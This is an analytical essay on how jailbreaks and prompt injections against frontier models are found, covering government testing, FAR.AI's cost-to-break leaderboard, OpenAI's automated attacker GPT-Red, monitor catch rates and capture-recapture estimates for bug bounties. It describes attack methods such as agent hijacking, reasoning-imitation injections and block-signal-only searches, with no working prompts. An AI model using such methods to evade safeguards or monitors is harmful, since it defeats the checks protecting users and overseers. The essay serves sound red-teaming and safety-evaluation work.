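The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the institute's tests of the biological safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. A bounty with a novelty rule would probably have paid nothing for the ten-minute attack, even though malicious users could have copied it much more easily than the new jailbreak.

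Commissioned testers find attacks that outsiders miss, partly because developers help them. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025, it had access to unreleased prototypes, internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and some of its findings were configuration errors that let harmful content bypass moderation.

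This help also makes the attacks less representative of real misuse. Late in testing, finding a universal jailbreak of the complete system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. But most of those flags came from developing the attack, so someone who obtained the finished jailbreak would presumably set off far fewer.

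In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an attack on ChatGPT agent that a bounty could easily have missed. CAISI discovered two software flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A bounty hunter who knew only about software might have stopped after finding the two flaws, with no demonstrable impact to report.

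Both institutes' work for OpenAI focused on weapons, cyberattacks and the security of agents. OpenAI's bounties cover many of the same risks, so bounty hunters and government testers could both miss a jailbreak that helps with fraud or harassment.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month of access, starting on June 3, 2026. The testers could see in real time how OpenAI's classifiers labelled each attempt. Many of them had worked on earlier launches, which saved time but may have led them to keep using familiar techniques. Before release, OpenAI fixed everything they found. It also worked to block the specific cyber jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

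### FAR.AI's hundredfold gap

The nonprofit research group FAR.AI designed the *AI Security Leaderboard* to test every model with the same attacks. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and continued only if at least four worked.

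| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this as a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of breaking a model. That fits Grok 4.5, since $14,000 is about 240 times $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures show only that the gap is at least about 50 times.

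The $58 and $14,000 figures are also calculated differently. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound for models on which it found none. If a set of attacks contains three successes on average, there is a 5% chance that it contains none, so FAR.AI calculates what an attacker would have to spend if the expected number were three. Testing more attacks without success would have raised this bound, so the gap partly depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran.

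The technical report also applies a single method to all four models, one that accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. By that method, the median cost across the five areas is $164 for Grok 4.5, $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least $14,200 for the other two. That is at least 87 times the cost for Grok and 36 times the cost for Gemini.

In biology, however, the random search found no universal jailbreak of any of the four models, perhaps partly because of grading errors. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must have varied somewhat between attacks,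 because ten expert attacks did pass the biology test on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the random search is weak evidence that the four models are equally well protected in biology.

FAR.AI's test also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. UK AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder, while none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced one. OpenAI changed the safeguards after UK AISI's test, so the two groups may have attacked different versions. Even so, an expert may be able to find a jailbreak for much less than $14,000, which is the price of FAR.AI's random search with its own tools. Six hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,200.

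The frequency of each technique in FAR.AI's test also doesn't reflect its frequency in real misuse. The researchers spread both sets of attacks roughly evenly over 23 basic strategies to cover many kinds of attack. This reduces the bias towards popular strategies, but the leaderboard can't show which ones criminals prefer.

### Automated attackers

Automated attackers can try far more ideas than people can. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks under the initial safeguards and none after OpenAI strengthened them. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak itself hardly reduced the model's abilities.

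UK AISI's specialists still found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, so skilled people with special access can find some that remain after even a huge automated search. OpenAI does not report whether these resembled anything the automated search had found.

In a different test, an automated attacker did much better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models with prompt injections. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting and completing their tasks. OpenAI then recreated Gray Swan's late 2025 prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts.

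An early version of GPT-Red also found what OpenAI calls a new class of attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the target model's own reasoning. It worked on GPT-5.1 at rates reaching 95% or more, but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Contestants in Gray Swan's original contest had made nearly 14,000 attempts using a similar idea. People and software both seem to have found this family of attacks, and such overlaps help estimate how many families remain undiscovered.

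The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, is weak at long back-and-forth attacks and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers keep finding attacks it misses. OpenAI's one-prompt rule for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty also discouraged long attacks. If a bounty and an automated attacker both miss the same kind of attack, comparing their results won't reveal the gap.

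Training a model on an automated attacker's output also makes that attacker a poor test of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In tests of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two tests differ in difficulty as well as in how closely they match the training, but the lower figure does not measure the model's resistance to attacks in general.

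Outside experts had already beaten one of Anthropic's systems that its bounty participants had not fully broken, and automation makes such results more likely. UK AISI developed an automated method that produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers using only information about whether the system blocked each input. People had found only one universal jailbreak during Anthropic's public demo in February 2025.

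### What developers see in real traffic

A developer's own traffic is the only one of these sources with real misuse, but the developer has to recognise it. In a test on difficult examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The examples included borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and invented conversations. They could not include a kind of attack that nobody at OpenAI had noticed or imagined, so the monitors may miss a much larger share of unfamiliar attacks.

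Suppose 1,000 conversations contain undisguised requests for harmful help and another 100 use a jailbreak that hides the request from the monitor. If the monitor catches 90% of the undisguised requests and 5% of the hidden ones, the developer sees 900 undisguised requests and five jailbreaks. Jailbreaks make up 9% of the misuse but less than 1% of what the developer sees. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would in principle correct this undercount. But if one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contains a jailbreak, reviewers would have to read an average of 100,000 to find one.

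Real traffic can still show where a company's synthetic tests are too easy. On OpenAI's cyber safety tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.998 on synthetic data and 0.981 on production data. If those scores are the share of requests the model handled safely, it failed about nine times as often on production data.

Public reports of misuse are even more selective. The *AI Security Leaderboard* cites several, including a lawsuit in Florida over mass shootings and the case of a soldier who used AI to plan a car explosion in Las Vegas. Such incidents become public because they cause damage or end up in court, and they don't necessarily involve jailbreaks. UK AISI found that some models answer certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

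### Estimating the total from the overlap

Suppose a bounty finds 20 families of attack, an independent team finds 15, and three families appear on both lists. The team therefore found 15% of the bounty's families. If it was equally likely to find any other family, its 15 families are about 15% of all those that exist, and the total is about 100:

20 × 15 / 3 = 100

Together, the two groups have found 32 different families, so about 68 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, capture-recapture doesn't need repeat reports within the bounty, so it can work even if a first-report rule has discouraged them.

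With so few families in common, chance has a large effect. Two shared families would give an estimate of 150, and five would give 60. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two searches are independent.

Let *pᵢ* be the bounty's chance of finding family *i* and *qᵢ* the team's chance. If *N* families exist, the estimate will be roughly

*N* / (1 + *C*)

where *C* is the covariance of *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* across families, divided by the product of their averages. When both groups tend to find the same easy attacks, *C* is positive and the estimate is too low. When rules steer them towards different attacks, *C* is negative and the estimate is too high. Here are two invented examples in which the groups still find 20 and 15 families:

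| | Both favour easy attacks | Rules steer them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Families that exist | 20 easy, 80 hard | 25 single-prompt, 25 long-conversation |
| Bounty finds | 16 easy, 4 hard | 18 single-prompt, 2 long-conversation |
| Team finds | 12 easy, 3 hard | 2 single-prompt, 13 long-conversation |
| Expected overlap | 9.75 | 2.48 |
| Estimated total | 31 | 121 |
| True total | 100 | 50 |

In the first example, the developer would conclude that about six families remained undiscovered, when the true number was about 75. An underestimate like this is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a poor search look nearly complete.

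Comparisons of real searches could err in either direction. FAR.AI's random and expert attacks tended to be most successful on the same combinations of model and area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations. This is an extreme case because both sets used the same 67 techniques, but bounty hunters and commissioned testers also read the same papers and forums. However, a novelty rule steers bounty hunters away from public techniques, while a test like FAR.AI's mainly uses them.

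Repairs also inflate the estimate. If a developer blocks the bounty's attacks before the second team starts, that team can't rediscover them, and the small overlap makes it look as though many more families exist than really do. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6 between rounds of testing, which made the model safer but means those rounds can't be used for this calculation. Both groups would have to attack the same unchanged version, preferably a private copy so that the developer could repair the public one.

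The developer also has to decide what counts as a family. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If each combination counted as its own family, two teams would almost never find the same one, and the estimate would be enormous. FAR.AI's correction for near-duplicates suggests a better approach. It measures the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques they use between them, leaving out any that every attack uses. Two attacks with four techniques each, three of them shared, overlap by 60% (3/5). If ten attacks were equally successful and every pair overlapped by 60%, the method would count them as about 1.6 distinct attacks.

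*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for studies of whether different assessors reach consistent results. A capture-recapture study would contribute to that work, but only the developer is likely to have both the list of bounty reports and the list of attacks found in other ways, because bounty participants must keep their findings secret.

The 12 families that the team found and the bounty missed may be more useful than the estimated total, because the developer can check each one against its bounty rules. If the rules would have rejected eight of them, changing the scope might help. If the rules would have rewarded them, the problem is more likely to be low pay, too few skilled participants, or finders who kept their attacks to themselves.

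### Changing the rules to fill the gaps

A developer that knows why its bounty misses certain attacks can choose a remedy for that step. These are five changes it could make on its own:

| Change | Chance it mainly raises | Main cost | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments for duplicates | Reporting | Copied reports and more triage | Gray Swan's contests pay for repeats, and Bugcrowd gives points |
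| Payments for retesting old attacks | Searching and acceptance | Paying for trivial variations | 0DIN reruns old attacks itself |
| Rotating scope | Searching | Wasted preparation and results that are hard to compare | OpenAI runs campaigns on particular harms |
| Rewards for low-probability attacks | Acceptance | More test runs and more flukes | OpenAI makes exceptions for some high-impact attacks |
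| Publishing accepted and rejected cases | Reporting and acceptance | Hints for attackers and imitators | Anthropic published examples with its draft severity scale |

Paying $100 for each of the first ten duplicate reports would add at most $1,000 to the cost of an attack family, and the developer could then distinguish an attack that one person found from one that ten people did. Copying is easier to detect for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because finders usually have to develop jailbreaks on the developer's service. The account of someone who found an attack independently should show earlier failed attempts, which a copier's account may lack. A cheat could fake those attempts, but $100 is little reward for the effort.

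A developer could pay outsiders to create new versions of old attacks, which it can't get by rerunning the original prompts. FAR.AI adapted public techniques because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. Paying outsiders a flat $500 to adapt each of 30 known methods to a new model would cost $15,000, less than half of Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak. A flat fee also removes the incentive to exaggerate a success, though the developer would have to check that people had really tried.

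Rotating a bounty program's scope could show whether it receives few reports because there are few attacks or because few people are looking. Suppose a program usually receives two fraud jailbreaks a month, then offers a temporary bonus for fraud and receives 20. Most of those attacks were probably available before the bonus gave people a reason to search for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to bounties that last only one or two months and target a specific product. A year-round program with a changing bonus would avoid much of that problem, because people could still report jailbreaks on other subjects.

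To reward attacks that rarely work, a developer needs cheap, reliable grading. It could run each attack 200 times and pay according to the number of successes. An attack that works 8% of the time would succeed about 16 times, but a grader that wrongly accepts 2% of failures would also record about four successes for an attack that never works. Staff would therefore have to check the accepted answers by hand before paying.

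Published cases are most helpful when the rules depend on judgement. One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would be severe if no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to go further by allowing appeals to independent experts and publishing how often they overrule those experts.

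Filling the gaps between companies requires a shared system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *FLARE-AI* by surveying 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing ways to report flaws, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. It mainly makes people more likely to report attacks they have already found, especially attacks that work on many companies' models. It pays nothing, so it gives people little added reason to search for new ones.

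Each additional organisation that receives a report makes a leak more likely and adds to the total work of triage. If 20 organisations each spend an hour on a worthless report, that wastes 20 hours. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which leaves less for a thief to steal, but the recipients would have to combine their records to count how many people found the same attack. People who have signed a strict bounty agreement may not be able to use FLARE-AI without the company's consent.

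Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of their reporting system with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting. Developers can also privately share what they receive. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.
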